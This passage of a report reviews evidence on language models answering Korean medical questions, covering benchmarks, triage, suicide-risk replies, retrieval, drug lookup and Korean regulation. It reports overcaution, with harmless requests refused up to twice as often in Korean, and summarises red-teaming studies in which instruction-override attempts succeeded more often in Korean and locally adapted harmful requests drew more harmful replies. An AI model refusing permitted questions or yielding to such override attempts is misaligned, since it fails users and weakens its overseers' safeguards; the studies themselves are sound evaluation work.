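The topics suited Japan, but the criteria for a good answer did not. One criterion required the answer to include an American or Russian crisis line. Another concerned the unsupervised use of clobetasol, a strong steroid that needs a prescription in Japan.

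The true share of criteria needing changes or replacement could be far below 61%. The criteria column adds up to 5,000, the number of conversations, but HealthBench has roughly ten criteria per conversation. The model apparently gave one label to each conversation's whole set, so a single American phone number could move ten criteria into the second row. If each criterion independently had only a 9% chance of being unsuitable, about 61% of sets of ten would contain at least one unsuitable criterion (1 − 0.91¹⁰). No clinician checked the labels.

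The kinds of mismatch found in Japan are more likely to apply to Korea than the percentages are. American crisis lines and questions about Medicare billing are useless in both countries, and a grader who applies the criteria literally could also penalise a sensible Korean diet. The verdict on clobetasol can't be applied to Korea, because it depends on how Korea classifies the product. Both countries use 119 for an ambulance, but their crisis lines differ. A Korean version of HealthBench would need Korean clinicians to review each criterion.

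### Local content is not always harder

Models do not fail on every question about Korea. Hong and colleagues compared four models on KMMLU-Pro and on a Korean translation of a general English-language test. The scores on the two tests were close in medicine and far apart in law. Much of a medical exam covers things that do not differ between countries, such as heart attacks.

Models can do well even on distinctly Korean subjects. OpenAI's o1 scored 95.5% on the herbal pharmacist exam, higher than on the dental exam (88.4%) and about the same as on the physician exam (96.7%). It scored lower on the exam for doctors of Korean medicine (83.3%) and much lower on the bar exam (49.3%). The herbal result may be due to the subject's overlap with Chinese medicine, on which there is plenty of text. Similarly, in the Brazilian case reports described earlier, models did at least as well on diseases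 common in Brazil as on the rest. Several models also scored higher on KorMedMCQA than on the American MedQA.

Local knowledge seems to be hardest for language models where it depends on a national choice that can't be worked out from biology, such as a screening age or the wording of a statute. This is an inference from exams that differ in difficulty, and a direct test would be better.

### Separating the language from the country

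Such a test would ask about each country's practice in both languages. "At what age does the national programme in Korea begin colorectal screening?" would appear in Korean and English, and so would the matching question about American recommendations. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| | Asked in English (%) | Asked in Korean (%) |
|---|---|---|
| American practice | 92 | 88 |
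| Korean practice | 74 | 76 |

The model's score depends more on which country's practice a question covers than on the language of the question. It scores higher on American practice than on Korean practice, by 18 points in English and 12 in Korean, an average of 15. English questions score 4 points higher than Korean ones on American practice but 2 points lower on Korean practice, an average gap of 1 point. Comparing only American questions in English with Korean questions in Korean would show a difference of 16 points, which might be wrongly attributed to language. Translating the questions would do little for this model, while giving it Korean documents might do a lot. The language gap also differs by 6 points between American and Korean practice, which would suggest that Korean wording helps the model find Korean facts.

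The 15-point gap would still include any difference in difficulty between the two sets of questions. A question about a Korean reimbursement rule with 11 conditions can't be fairly compared with an American question about a phone number, so the two sets need the same mix of topics. *KMMMU* makes a similar correction by reporting the gap between Korean-specific questions and others both before and after adjusting for academic subject. Clinicians in each country should write the questions for that country, and every answer needs an official source and a date.

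The language of the instructions can also affect a model's score. On KMMLU-Pro, Llama 4 Scout scored 58.1% with English instructions and 28.7% with Korean ones, although the questions stayed in Korean. The model kept ending its replies with an English phrase instead of the required Korean format, so at least part of the drop probably came from how the scoring software read the answers.

It would also be worth repeating the questions without naming a country, as most people ask them, and recording which country's answer the model gives and whether it says which country the answer is for or asks where the person lives. A question in Korean strongly suggests that the person is in Korea, but some Korean speakers live elsewhere, and one in Los Angeles would need to call 911.

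## Refusals, urgent warnings and false premises

A model that has learned Korean medical practice can still fail a user by refusing an ordinary question, leaving out an urgent warning or answering as if a mistaken belief were true. Developers try to prevent these failures with safety training, a later stage in which the model learns from ratings and from sample answers, most of which are in English.

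The training can carry over to Korean because the model uses the same parameters for both languages. If the model processes a harmful Korean request much as it would the English version, it will probably refuse both. If it processes them differently, it may comply with the Korean request. The model may also become too cautious in Korean and refuse harmless questions.

A refusal rate doesn't measure whether medical advice is right. A model could refuse every illegal request in a test and still give a parent the wrong dose. Counting refusals can also make a failure to help look like caution, as it would have with Gemma 2 in Hausa. Most of the Korean evidence is about refusing harmful requests, which is only one of the three meanings of safety, and those requests aren't medical.

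### The joint test by national institutes

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by government AI safety institutes and similar bodies, including South Korea's. The participants gave two older open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, the same prompts in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, other crime and attempts to override the model's instructions.

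Human reviewers found an average of 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Results were usually a little worse in the other languages than in English, but on privacy several of those languages had better results than English.

The models' clearest weakness in Korean was in resisting attempts to override their instructions. Korea's institute counted 127 cases in which the Korean and English replies really differed. The attempt succeeded only in Korean in 98 of them and only in English in 29. McNemar's test gives (98 − 29)² / 127 ≈ 37.5, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. If the count covers both models, the 251 prompts gave 502 pairs of replies, and the gap is 69 / 502, or about 14 percentage points. But each language had only one full run, and a model can fail this kind of test without producing anything dangerous.

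An automatic grader disagreed with the human reviewers on 6.7% of the Korean replies and 18.9% of the Japanese ones. Across the languages, the most common reason was that a reply began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. The grader often accepted these replies. A medical equivalent would be a reply that says "please consult a doctor" and then gives a dangerous dose.

The human verdicts were uncertain too, so the 6.7% isn't the grader's error rate. Korea's four reviewers sometimes disagreed significantly, and some changed their own verdicts when they reviewed them again. Korean replies tended to avoid a direct "no", so software that searches for phrases like "I can't help" would miss some refusals.

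The language of a grading model's instructions can change its ratings. In one example from *KSAFE-MM* (2026), a Korean safety test with images, the same grading model rated a reply about photo manipulation unsafe when its instructions were in English and safe when they were in Korean. A researcher who translates the grading instructions along with the questions could mistake this difference in grading for a change in the model being tested.

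### When Korean wording lowers harmful output

A larger Korean test suggests the opposite. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 1,235 harmful requests about national security and public safety, on subjects such as weapons and terrorism. They wrote 670 of these in four versions, combining English or Korean with American or Korean institutions and places, which separates the effect of the language from that of the country.

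Each request had up to seven yes-or-no criteria for harmful content, weighted from 1 to 3 by danger. A reply's score is the weighted share of criteria it meets. If the criteria have weights of 3, 2 and 1 and the reply meets only the last two, it scores (2 + 1) / 6, or 50 out of 100. A safe refusal scores 0.

Switching from English to Korean lowered the harm score by about 10 points on average, and switching from an American to a Korean setting lowered it by about 4. Mistral Large 3 had the largest drop from the change of language, at 28 points.

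Some of this was indiscriminate caution. Each harmful request had a harmless counterpart on a similar topic, and models refused these more often in Korean too, in some cases about twice as often. In medicine, that would leave more ordinary questions unanswered. Refusals don't explain the whole drop, because among replies that engaged with the request, 12 of the 14 models still produced less harmful content in Korean. They may have been more careful in Korean, or their harm scores may have been lower only because their answers were less detailed and capable.

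The wording of the requests also played a part. The red-teamers had refined it over many attempts against American models, and some of its effect may have been lost in translation. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the test with plain requests of one or two sentences:

| Models | Korean compared with English, elaborate requests | Korean compared with English, plain requests |
|---|---|---|
| Five proprietary models | 4.0 points lower | 4.5 points lower |
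| Five open-weight models | 13.7 points lower | 6.0 points higher |

The first results column shows harm scores and the second shows the share of requests the models complied with, so only the directions of the differences are comparable. The proprietary models were more cautious in Korean in both columns. The open-weight models complied more often in Korean when the request was plain, which fits the weakness that the joint test found in two older open-weight models. Across all 14 models, the average difference on plain requests was only 0.9 points, because the opposite differences in the two groups nearly cancelled out.

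### Translated requests and local ones

Choi, Lim and Kim (2026), in *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts*, compared direct translations of English requests with matching versions adapted to local content. In Korean, they made 500 direct translations and 500 adapted versions with content from Korean news, laws and online communities. They did the same in Japanese, Thai and Khmer.

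Four small open-weight models gave harmful replies to 29.1% of the translated Korean requests and 38.2% of the locally adapted ones. The increase ranged from 2.8 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B to 14.8 for Gemma 3 12B. Testing only the translated requests would therefore have understated the risk from these models.

Korean can lower harmful output even if translated tests make it look safer than it is. Lee and colleagues compared Korean with English, while Choi and colleagues compared translated requests with locally adapted ones, both in Korean. Suppose a model gives harmful replies to 45% of requests in English, 30% in translated Korean and 38% in locally adapted Korean (the numbers are invented). Both Korean rates are lower than the English rate, but the translated test understates the rate for locally adapted Korean by 8 percentage points.

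A Korean setting slightly lowered the harm score in *ROK-FORTRESS* but raised the rate of harmful replies in the other study. Differences in method could explain this. Lee and colleagues replaced American names with Korean ones and kept the rest of the request. Choi and colleagues had a language model build new scenarios around Korean material, which may also have made the requests more specific or more persuasive. Choi and colleagues also tested only small models and used only GPT-4.1 to judge the replies.

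The 9.1-point average is also a poor guide to medicine. In the two categories closest to medicine, local content raised the Korean rate by 3.0 points for prohibited advice and lowered it by 15.5 points for false or misleading information. Each category had about 42 requests, tested on four models, so those changes amount to roughly 5 and 26 replies. A Korean medical test should include requests written in Korea, but these results don't show how much difference they would make.

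### Medical models in Japanese and English

The closest medical evidence is Japanese. In *JMedEthicBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models on 2,345 conversations designed to make them violate the Japan Medical Association's ethical guidelines. Two language models scored each reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest), and a model passed a conversation if all three of its replies scored above 2.

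Most of the commercial models passed more than 85% of the conversations in Japanese. Six models with medical training did far worse, and worse still on an equivalent English test:

| Medical model | Passed in Japanese (%) | Passed in English (%) |
|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-72B | 36.1 | 15.4 |
| MedGemma 27B | 34.8 | 16.1 |
| MedGemma 4B | 26.1 | 16.4 |
| II-Medical-32B | 16.9 | 8.0 |
| II-Medical-8B | 14.7 | 8.0 |
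| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | 13.5 | 9.5 |

These models did not do better in English, which suggests that weak Japanese was not the main problem. Comparing Qwen3 with the II-Medical models, which are versions of Qwen3 with extra medical training, points more directly to that training as the cause. In Japanese, Qwen3-8B had an average safety score of 5.60 and II-Medical-8B had 4.50. For the 32-billion-parameter versions, the scores were 6.40 and 4.85. The extra training may have overwritten part of the earlier safety training.

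Liu and colleagues reasonably conclude that language doesn't account for the poor results, but it still made a difference of up to 21 points. The choice of requests may have contributed to that difference. The team kept only requests that at least two of five general models had refused in Japanese, so the Japanese versions were already fairly easy to recognise as harmful. Two of those five, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were also among the commercial models in the main test, which may have raised their scores. The team ran the English test only on the medical models, so it can't show whether general models also do worse in English.

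There is no Korean version, but the loss from medical training appeared when the language stayed the same, so it could well affect Korean answers too. A hospital that chooses a medical model by its exam score should also check which requests the model refuses.

### Saying "unsure"

A safe model should also admit when it doesn't know. *CLINIC* (Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 28,800 health items in 15 languages, including Korean. In one task, it instructed the models to decline if they were unsure and counted how often they declined instead of giving a wrong answer.

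In Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali, three medical models declined 40% to 42% of the time, compared with 91% for DeepSeek-R1. The small model Phi-4-mini also reached 91% in these languages but only 25% in Swahili, Hausa, Nepali and Somali. Ghosh and colleagues average Korean with English and six other well-resourced languages, so these results can't show a gap between Korean and English. The medical models also did poorly in the well-resourced group.

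Another task tested whether models go along with a user's mistaken medical belief. The score is the reply's similarity to a correct answer minus its similarity to one that agrees with the user. Every model averaged less than 0.09 in every group of languages, so the replies were about equally similar to both. The low scores probably reflect the measure more than the models, because an answer that corrects a belief and one that accepts it discuss the same disease and treatment in much the same words.

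### Questions with a false premise

Someone might ask, "감기를 빨리 낫게 하려고 남은 항생제를 먹으려는데, 하루에 몇 번 먹어야 하나요?" ("I'm going to take some leftover antibiotics to get over my cold faster. How many times a day should I take them?"). A reply that gives only a schedule reinforces the false belief that antibiotics cure colds, and a refusal leaves it uncorrected. A useful reply corrects the belief and explains what would help with the cold.

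Palnitkar, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Safer in Translation?*, tested this with 500 cancer questions that contain a false assumption, translated into each of five Indian languages. GPT-4o judged whether the replies corrected it. The table gives the percentage of replies that fully did so, with English figures from an earlier study:

| Model | English, earlier study | Hindi | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
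| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.5 | 47.5 | 10.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 15.4 | 75.1 | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | 5.8 | 84.5 | 85.3 |

These results don't show that patients should ask in Hindi. Palnitkar and colleagues didn't rerun the English questions, and the earlier study used a slightly larger set. GPT-4o also did worse than GPT-4 Turbo in English but better in the other two languages, which suggests that something besides the language changed. The translations may have made the hidden assumptions more obvious, or the judge may have been more lenient with replies in Indian languages. Palnitkar and colleagues attribute the difference to features of the languages' grammar, but they didn't test that explanation.

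The comparison between Hindi and Tamil is more reliable because the questions and grading method were the same in both languages. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of correcting false assumptions was 37.5 percentage points higher in Hindi than in Tamil, while GPT-4o performed about equally well in both. As with exam questions, the gap between languages depends on the model. A Korean version of the test would need new English results from the same models, collected on the same day as the Korean ones.

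### Urgent cases in Korean emergency departments

*Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tested how models judge urgency, using 1,057 conversations between nurses and real patients at three Korean hospitals. The models read the Korean transcripts and placed each patient at level 3, 4 or 5 of Korea's triage scale, where 1 is the most critical. The researchers counted level 3 as urgent and compared the results with the nurses' decisions.

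They used a basic prompt and then a longer one with three examples and an instruction to lean towards urgency when in doubt. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Urgent patients missed, basic prompt | Urgent patients missed, longer prompt | False alarms, basic prompt | False alarms, longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.1 | 15.0 | 76.7 | 57.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 18.7 | 27.6 | 57.1 | 41.9 |
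| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.1 | 10.8 | 11.1 | 66.9 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 35.5 | 15.8 | 41.9 | 54.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.8 | 39.4 | 27.7 | 38.9 |

A false alarm here means that the model called a non-urgent patient urgent. The longer prompt cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's miss rate for urgent patients by two thirds, but it made GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro miss more of them, despite the instruction to be cautious.

The best model tested by Lee and colleagues scored 73.8%. A program that called every patient urgent would have scored 72.0%, because that share of the patients were urgent, so the result is weak evidence for their description of the models as accurate. The study also had no English version for comparison, so it can't support their suggestion that some models perform robustly outside English.

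The three most accurate models made some of the same errors. They often rated minor injuries as too urgent when the patient mentioned pain or bleeding. All three also rated the same 33 urgent patients too low. Twelve of these patients had come from another clinic or hospital, which the transcripts didn't mention, and others had played down their symptoms. Someone typing at home may do the same, with no nurse there to ask follow-up questions.

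The study left out patients at triage levels 1 and 2 because asking for their consent could have delayed treatment. It therefore can't show whether a model recognises the most dangerous emergencies in Korean. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and they assigned triage levels rather than advising patients.

### Suicide risk and false reassurance

Korea's suicide hotline, 109, answered fewer than half of its daily calls in the first quarter of 2026, according to the Korea Herald's *Korea’s suicide fix starts with answering calls*. A suicidal user may therefore not reach anyone even when a chatbot gives the correct number, so what the chatbot writes next matters.

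*Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd and Paeth, 2025) found that the open model OLMo 2 32B became less likely to invite further conversation as users gave more signs of risk. A person in crisis could experience this as abandonment, but a test that looked only for harmful content would have missed it.

The scoring guide in *Between Help and Harm* (2025) gives the top rating only to replies that check whether the person is safe, provide accurate local crisis lines and follow up. In the published version of the study, Arnaiz-Rodriguez et al. (2026) found that all the models handled indirect or ambiguous signs of risk poorly and relied on formulaic replies. Korean has its own ambiguous phrases, such as "다 내려놓고 싶어요" ("I want to let go of everything"), which could come from someone who wants to quit a job or someone who is thinking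 of suicide.

Chatbots give wrong referrals in English too. ChatGPT consistently gave an outdated American hotline number in a study described in PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds*. The nonprofit Transluce ran more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model versions and found that modern chatbots very rarely encourage suicide directly, according to Jordan News' *A Concerning Gap in AI Chatbots*.

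There seems to be no published Korean test of how chatbots reply to suicidal users. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) tested a different task, recognising risk. The models, which would support helpline operators, were trained to separate high-risk calls from the rest using transcripts of real calls. The best Arabic model scored 81.19 out of 100, and the best English model scored 85.00.

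There is even less evidence on false reassurance in Korean. The man whose chatbot made his stomach pain sound minor is a single case, which doesn't show how often this happens or whether an English reply would have been different. Language may affect tone. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026) describes research in which Anthropic found its model Claude warmer and more reassuring in Hindi and more likely to challenge assumptions in English. The account doesn't mention Korean.

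A test could give a model short symptom descriptions in Korean and English, each in two versions that are identical except that one includes a danger sign, such as blood in the stool. Doctors would count how often the model reassured someone who needed urgent care and how often it alarmed someone who didn't.

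## Ways to narrow the gap and their tested effects

A remedy helps only if it addresses the step that failed. Giving a model the current Korean screening schedule can correct an outdated screening age in its answer, but it won't help a model that mistakes 게보린 (Geworin) for a different drug. Translating the question into English first can help a model with weak Korean, as described earlier, but can worsen the answers of one that is about equally good in both languages. Researchers have also tested looking up documents or drug records, reasoning in two languages, and further training. Most of these tests have no English version, so they can show whether Korean answers improved but not whether the language gap narrowed.

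### Looking up documents

In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. The model can then use facts it never learned, including rules that changed after its training. The usual search method turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers, which are close together when the meanings are similar, and picks the passages closest to the question.

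In the Korean consultation study mentioned earlier, Choi and colleagues collected 487,277 passages from hospital websites, textbooks, search engines' health pages and the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety. Five open-weight models answered 226 Korean questions, most of them about seven common conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and gastritis. Each model answered alone, with retrieval, and with retrieval plus a filter. The table gives the average of the accuracy, safety and helpfulness scores, each out of 5.

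| Model | Alone | With retrieval | With retrieval and filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 4.25 | 4.28 | 4.37 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.79 | 3.80 | 4.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.70 | 3.64 | 3.79 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 4.43 | 4.46 | 4.51 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 4.42 | 4.34 | 4.48 |

Retrieval alone did not significantly improve any model, and Llama and Gemma scored lower with it. Choi and colleagues report that adding the filter significantly improved every model except Gemma.

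Plain retrieval worked poorly because patients often mention their symptoms in the middle of a long story. One person wrote about losing weight after a clear colonoscopy and mentioned feeling slightly depressed and unmotivated. The search returned a passage on desquamative interstitial pneumonia, a rare lung disease. Metadata filtering has a model pick out the diseases, symptoms and drugs in the message, then uses those terms to narrow the search. With this filter, the search returned a page on depressive disorder. Another person's vision went black during sprints and heavy lifting, and their ears felt blocked. Plain retrieval found a passage about the tube that connects the ear to the throat, while the filtered search found one about iron-deficiency anaemia.

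A passage that matches the patient's words can still be the wrong one. Weight loss has many causes besides depression, so a page that fits the patient's own guess might lead the model to overlook the others. In a third example, about dark blood from a mother's drip needle, the filter returns a page on the seminal vesicles, which women don't have, in the Korean version and a page on diabetes in the English version. One of the two is probably a copying error, and neither page would explain the dark blood. Choi and colleagues didn't measure how often the filter picks the wrong terms.

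It is also unclear who scored the answers. The abstract names an emergency medicine specialist, but in the methods section the specialist supplies the reference answers, and the scoring follows a written prompt that reads like an instruction to a language model. The paper reports no check by a second grader. Answers also earned safety points for stock warnings that AI can't replace a doctor, which a model can add to a dangerous answer.

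Some of the P values don't fit the two-sided test that Choi and colleagues describe. Gemma's average fell by 0.08 with retrieval alone, and the P value is at least 0.99, yet a rise of 0.08 in gpt-oss-20B has a P value of 0.03. A one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, gives values near 1 when scores fall. If the whole table is one-sided, doubling the values would give 0.06 for gpt-oss-20B and 0.08 for Llama, and only Qwen and Mistral would have improved significantly. (Mistral's value for retrieval alone doesn't fit a one-sided test, so the table may contain other errors.)

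The choice of model affected scores more than the documents did. Qwen3 4B, the smallest of the five, scored higher without documents than Mistral or Llama did with filtered retrieval. That may be partly because the questions covered common conditions, which models already have a lot of information about. Documents could help more with Korean reimbursement rules or new products, but they have limits there too. In the cancer drug test described earlier, six strong models were given the official Korean criteria and still filled in facts missing from the patient's record.

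### Looking up the drug

Searching by meaning is too loose for drug names, because passages about two different painkillers can be very similar. A safer system finds the exact product before the model writes anything:

1. It finds the product names in the message and removes words for the form, such as 정 (tablet) or 캡슐 (capsule).
2. It matches each name against a register of approved products. If several products fit, or none does, it asks the user to read the name and strength from the box.
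3. It takes every ingredient and its amount per tablet from the register.
4. It converts the ingredient names to one standard form, so that "paracetamol" and 아세트아미노펜 count as the same drug.
5. It adds up the daily amount of each ingredient, checks for interactions and fetches the official label.
6. The model writes its answer from these results.

In the earlier example of acetaminophen in two painkillers, the system would ask how many tablets the person took and calculate the total, and the model would only have to explain that total.

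PhAI, the Korean pharmacists' assistant, uses part of this approach. It fetches the approved label for each medicine by a fixed rule instead of searching for similar text, and its prompt includes criteria for reviewing medicines in Korean practice. Chae and colleagues tested it five times on each of six standard cases, three of older people living at home and three in long-term care. Measured against an expert panel's answers, it was 94.1% accurate at finding problems with the medicines and 91.8% at recommending how to address them. On the items the study classed as clinically essential, it scored 96.0%, while expert pharmacists averaged 83.4%.

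PhAI was consistent across repeated runs, but six cases can't cover many drugs or unusual brand names. Chae and colleagues report no results without the label lookup, so we can't tell from their study how much it contributed. Of the 25 pharmacists who rated PhAI after using it at least twice, 80% said it shortened their reviews. The study didn't measure whether patients had fewer side effects.

*An Offline Smartphone Check for Drug Interactions and Past Reactions*, the Bangladeshi project described earlier, matches brands to ingredients by merging two registers into a dictionary of 27,880 brands and 1,682 ingredients. The software removes salt names, so "ceftriaxone sodium" becomes "ceftriaxone", and treats acetaminophen and paracetamol as one drug. It also proposed 48 corrections for likely typing errors. A reviewer checked them all and blocked three, including one that would have changed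 sodium carbonate to sodium bicarbonate.

The dictionary lists every possible ingredient for the 93 brand names whose ingredients differ by form, because an extra ingredient causes at worst a needless warning, while a missing one can hide an interaction. This works for checking interactions but not for adding up doses. If a Korean brand contained acetaminophen only in its tablets, counting it for the syrup as well would give a false total, so a system that adds up doses has to ask which form the person took.

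The app reads handwritten prescriptions, so it often has to choose between similar names. It adds up the probabilities of all the brands with the same ingredients. Suppose it gives Rosumax a probability of 0.48, Rosuva 0.46 and all other brands 0.06 (invented numbers). Rosumax and Rosuva contain the same drug, so the probability of that drug is 0.48 + 0.46 = 0.94. A Korean system could treat misspelled names the same way. This would identify the ingredient but not the strength, which can differ between products in the same range, such as Tylenol.

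The app accepts the ingredient above a high cutoff, asks the doctor to confirm it a little below that cutoff, and otherwise leaves the line for a manual check. On real prescriptions, it accepted the right ingredient for 36.0% of the lines and a wrong one for 2.2%, so about one in 17 accepted ingredients was wrong. Confirmation can also let errors through. During testing, the developer confirmed "Relaxo" for a line that said "Rolac 25", and the app then warned of an interaction between drugs that weren't both on the prescription.

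Typed questions avoid the handwriting problem, but only 875 of the dictionary's ingredients appear in its table of interactions, partly because the table leaves out many vitamins, minerals and vaccines. If a drug is missing from the table, finding no interaction is not evidence that it is safe to combine with another drug.

The most direct Korean evidence on drug lookup is still the earlier test by Bang and colleagues, in which GPT-4o mini was much more accurate with government records.

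### Reasoning in two languages

Translating a question and reasoning only in English can leave out information the model would use when reasoning in Korean. In *MED-COREASONER*, Gao, Tong and colleagues (2026) had models reason in both languages and combine the results. The model translates the question into English, reasons about the English and Korean versions independently, and shortens each chain of reasoning to an ordered list of medical concepts.

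The software starts with the English list and adds each Korean concept next to its closest English match if their similarity is above 0.5. It then retrieves passages in both languages from the MSD Manuals, a medical reference work. The model writes its answer in Korean using the original question, the combined list and the passages.

These are the Korean results on the medical parts of two multiple-choice tests, with 1,505 and 687 questions:

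| Model | Global-MMLU, alone (%) | Global-MMLU, with method (%) | MMLU-ProX, alone (%) | MMLU-ProX, with method (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 82.86 | 88.90 | 70.45 | 76.85 |
| GPT-4o | 81.45 | 83.77 | 65.94 | 71.62 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 77.54 | 86.58 | 61.28 | 72.34 |
| Qwen3-30B | 72.69 | 75.48 | 54.15 | 59.39 |

With the method, GPT-5.1 made about a third fewer errors in Korean on the first test. The differences between languages also shrank. GPT-5.1 scored 3.4 points lower in Korean than in French without the method and 0.4 points higher with it. There are no English scores, so the effect on the gap between Korean and English is unknown.

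Part of the gain comes from the extra documents and computing time. A simpler method with retrieval and step-by-step reasoning, apparently also using GPT-4o, scored 81.26% and 67.83% in Korean. The full method scored 2.5 and 3.8 points higher, which is a fairer estimate of what the second language and the combined list add. Gao and colleagues also ran the reasoning models at a low effort setting, so GPT-5.1 might have gained some of the same points by reasoning for longer.

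Under the similarity rule, a Korean concept is added to the list only if it resembles an English one, so the concepts most specific to Korea, such as a reimbursement category, are the most likely to be left out. The test couldn't detect this loss because both sets of questions were translated from English. The MSD Manuals are also a poor source for Korean insurance rules.

Four physicians, one of them Korean, each compared ten pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair from the method and the other from GPT-5.1 alone, without knowing which was which. All of the answers had reached the right conclusion. The physicians preferred the method's answer for its fit with local practice in 52.5% of the pairs and rated 32.5% as ties. On safety, they preferred the method's answer in 40% of the pairs and rated 50% as ties. The Korean physician's ten pairs are too few to support a conclusion about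 Korean, and Gao and colleagues don't report them separately.

In one Korean case, a man with frostbite had black toes, a fever, growing confusion and a skin infection spreading up his foot. GPT-5.1 chose antibiotics as the first treatment. The combined method's answer was that he also needed surgery to take out the dead tissue, because antibiotics alone can't remove the source of the infection. The physician who marked the two answers judged this reasoning more accurate.

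The method needs several model calls per question, which makes it slower and more expensive. Gao and colleagues recommend it for cases that aren't urgent. It would suit a second opinion on a difficult case better than a question about a possible recent acetaminophen overdose.

### Further training

Training a small model on medical text in several languages can raise its scores considerably. Yang and colleagues trained models on 12 of the 20 languages in their GlobMed dataset, including Korean, and called the results GlobMed-LLMs. The average accuracy of MedGemma 4B rose from 42.00% to 57.30%, and that of Qwen3-4B from 43.80% to 62.17%. The trained Qwen model came close to MedGemma 27B (64.79%), which is nearly seven times its size. The smaller model could be much cheaper for a hospital that has to run a model on its own computers.

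The gain in Korean is probably smaller than these averages. Both models improved in every well-resourced language, but the largest gains were in languages such as Wolof and Zulu, where they started very low. The training and test questions also came from the same family of datasets, so the models may partly have learned the format. Yang and colleagues tested them only on structured tasks such as multiple-choice questions, not on written answers to patients.

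Medical training doesn't reliably improve a model's performance, even on exams. Yang and colleagues compared other medical models with the general models they were based on. MedGemma improved, the larger HuatuoGPT-o1 models gained less than four percentage points, and several others got worse, some by more than 20%. In the Japanese safety test described earlier, medical training was also associated with weaker refusals of harmful requests. A hospital should therefore compare a medical model with its general version on both accuracy and safety.

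The best-known Korean medical model is KMed.ai, which Seoul National University Hospital developed with Naver. It summarises patient records and makes recommendations based on insurance criteria and recent research. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Sharing Leading Models in Public Healthcare AI*, a hospital official said it scored 96.4 points on the previous year's national licensing exam and later 98. General models do about as well. In Hong and colleagues' test, OpenAI's o1 scored 96.7% on the physician exam, though the questions may have been different.

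Neither score shows whether the model improves patient care. The same article reports that medication errors at a sister hospital fell from a potential rate of 1.22% to 0.0002%, but this was due to barcodes and radio tags that check each dose against the prescription, not to KMed.ai. Showing a benefit from the model would require comparing care with and without it, for example by counting wrong prescriptions or insurance claims that the review agency rejects.

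In August 2026 the South Korean government adopted a strategy that includes a "sovereign" medical AI, built on Korean medical data and Korean models (배, 2026, *보건소부터 공공병원까지 AI로 연결…'한국형 소버린 의료AI'도 개발*, "AI to link health centres and public hospitals, with a Korean sovereign medical AI"). Korean data could help with local products and rules, but the earlier comparisons of CLOVA X with other models give no reason to assume that a Korean model will be more accurate on general medicine.

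### What Korean regulators require

Korea regulates medical AI mainly under the Digital Medical Products Act, in force since 24 January 2025. The Act's articles cover product classification, approval of clinical study plans, assessment in real-world use, software for professionals, and labelling, according to an English list from the Ministry of Food and Drug Safety (MFDS, 2024). Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025) write in *Digital Healthcare 2025* that the Act contains no detailed technical standards for individual products. Two ministry notices from April 2025 set the rules for classifying and reviewing products (Shin & Kim, *식약처, 디지털의료기기 관련 가이드라인 6종 제개정* ["The ministry issues and revises six guidelines on digital medical devices"], 2025).

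Whether these rules apply depends on what the software is for. The ministry's January 2025 guideline on generative AI gives examples, which Shin & Kim's summary of it reproduces:

| Counts as a medical device | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Software that analyses patient records and generates a treatment plan | Software that only stores, searches or summarises patient records |
| Software that detects early signs of Parkinson's disease in voice recordings and writes a summary | Software that turns a clinician's spoken notes into a written summary |

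Some functions of a product like KMed.ai could count as a medical device while others don't. Its record summaries resemble the examples in the second column, but its recommendations are a form of clinical decision support, which typically makes AI a device that needs the ministry's approval, according to Chambers' *Digital Healthcare 2025* (2025). A general chatbot that answers a question about Tylenol probably falls outside the rules if its developer doesn't offer it for a medical purpose. The tools that most patients use may therefore never get a medical review.

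A company that seeks approval has to explain how its model works, submit performance results and clinical evidence, and give warnings for use, such as the need for a clinician to check the output. Kwon (2025), in *Regulatory Update on Medical Devices in the Republic of Korea*, a ministry presentation, says that the evidence no longer has to come only from trials on patients and can include other health data, including evidence from everyday use. In April 2025, the ministry approved the first Korean clinical trial of a generative AI device, which drafts X-ray reports, according to Yoo (2025), in *GenAI medical device approved for clinical trial in South Korea*.

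There appears to be no general requirement to test these products in Korean. The titles of the Act's articles don't mention language, and neither Kwon's presentation nor Shin & Kim's summary includes a Korean-language test among the requirements. A reviewer could still ask for one. *Regulatory Approaches to Cybersecurity Risk Management for AI-Enabled Medical Device Software* lists hallucination, inconsistent answers and "domain shift" among the guideline's hazards. Domain shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. A model trained and tested on English records, then used by a hospital on Korean ones, would fit that description.

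In August 2026 the ministry also set out criteria for certifying how companies manage AI devices, according to ZDNet Korea, and in September it issued a guideline on reviewing software for professionals, according to Newspim. In October the Health Ministry and the World Health Organization announced a declaration in Seoul that health AI should operate only within its validated uses and under human oversight, ZDNet Korea reports. If "validated" includes the language of use, testing in English would not be enough for a Korean hospital, but the declaration doesn't have the force of law.

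### A minimum test for a hospital

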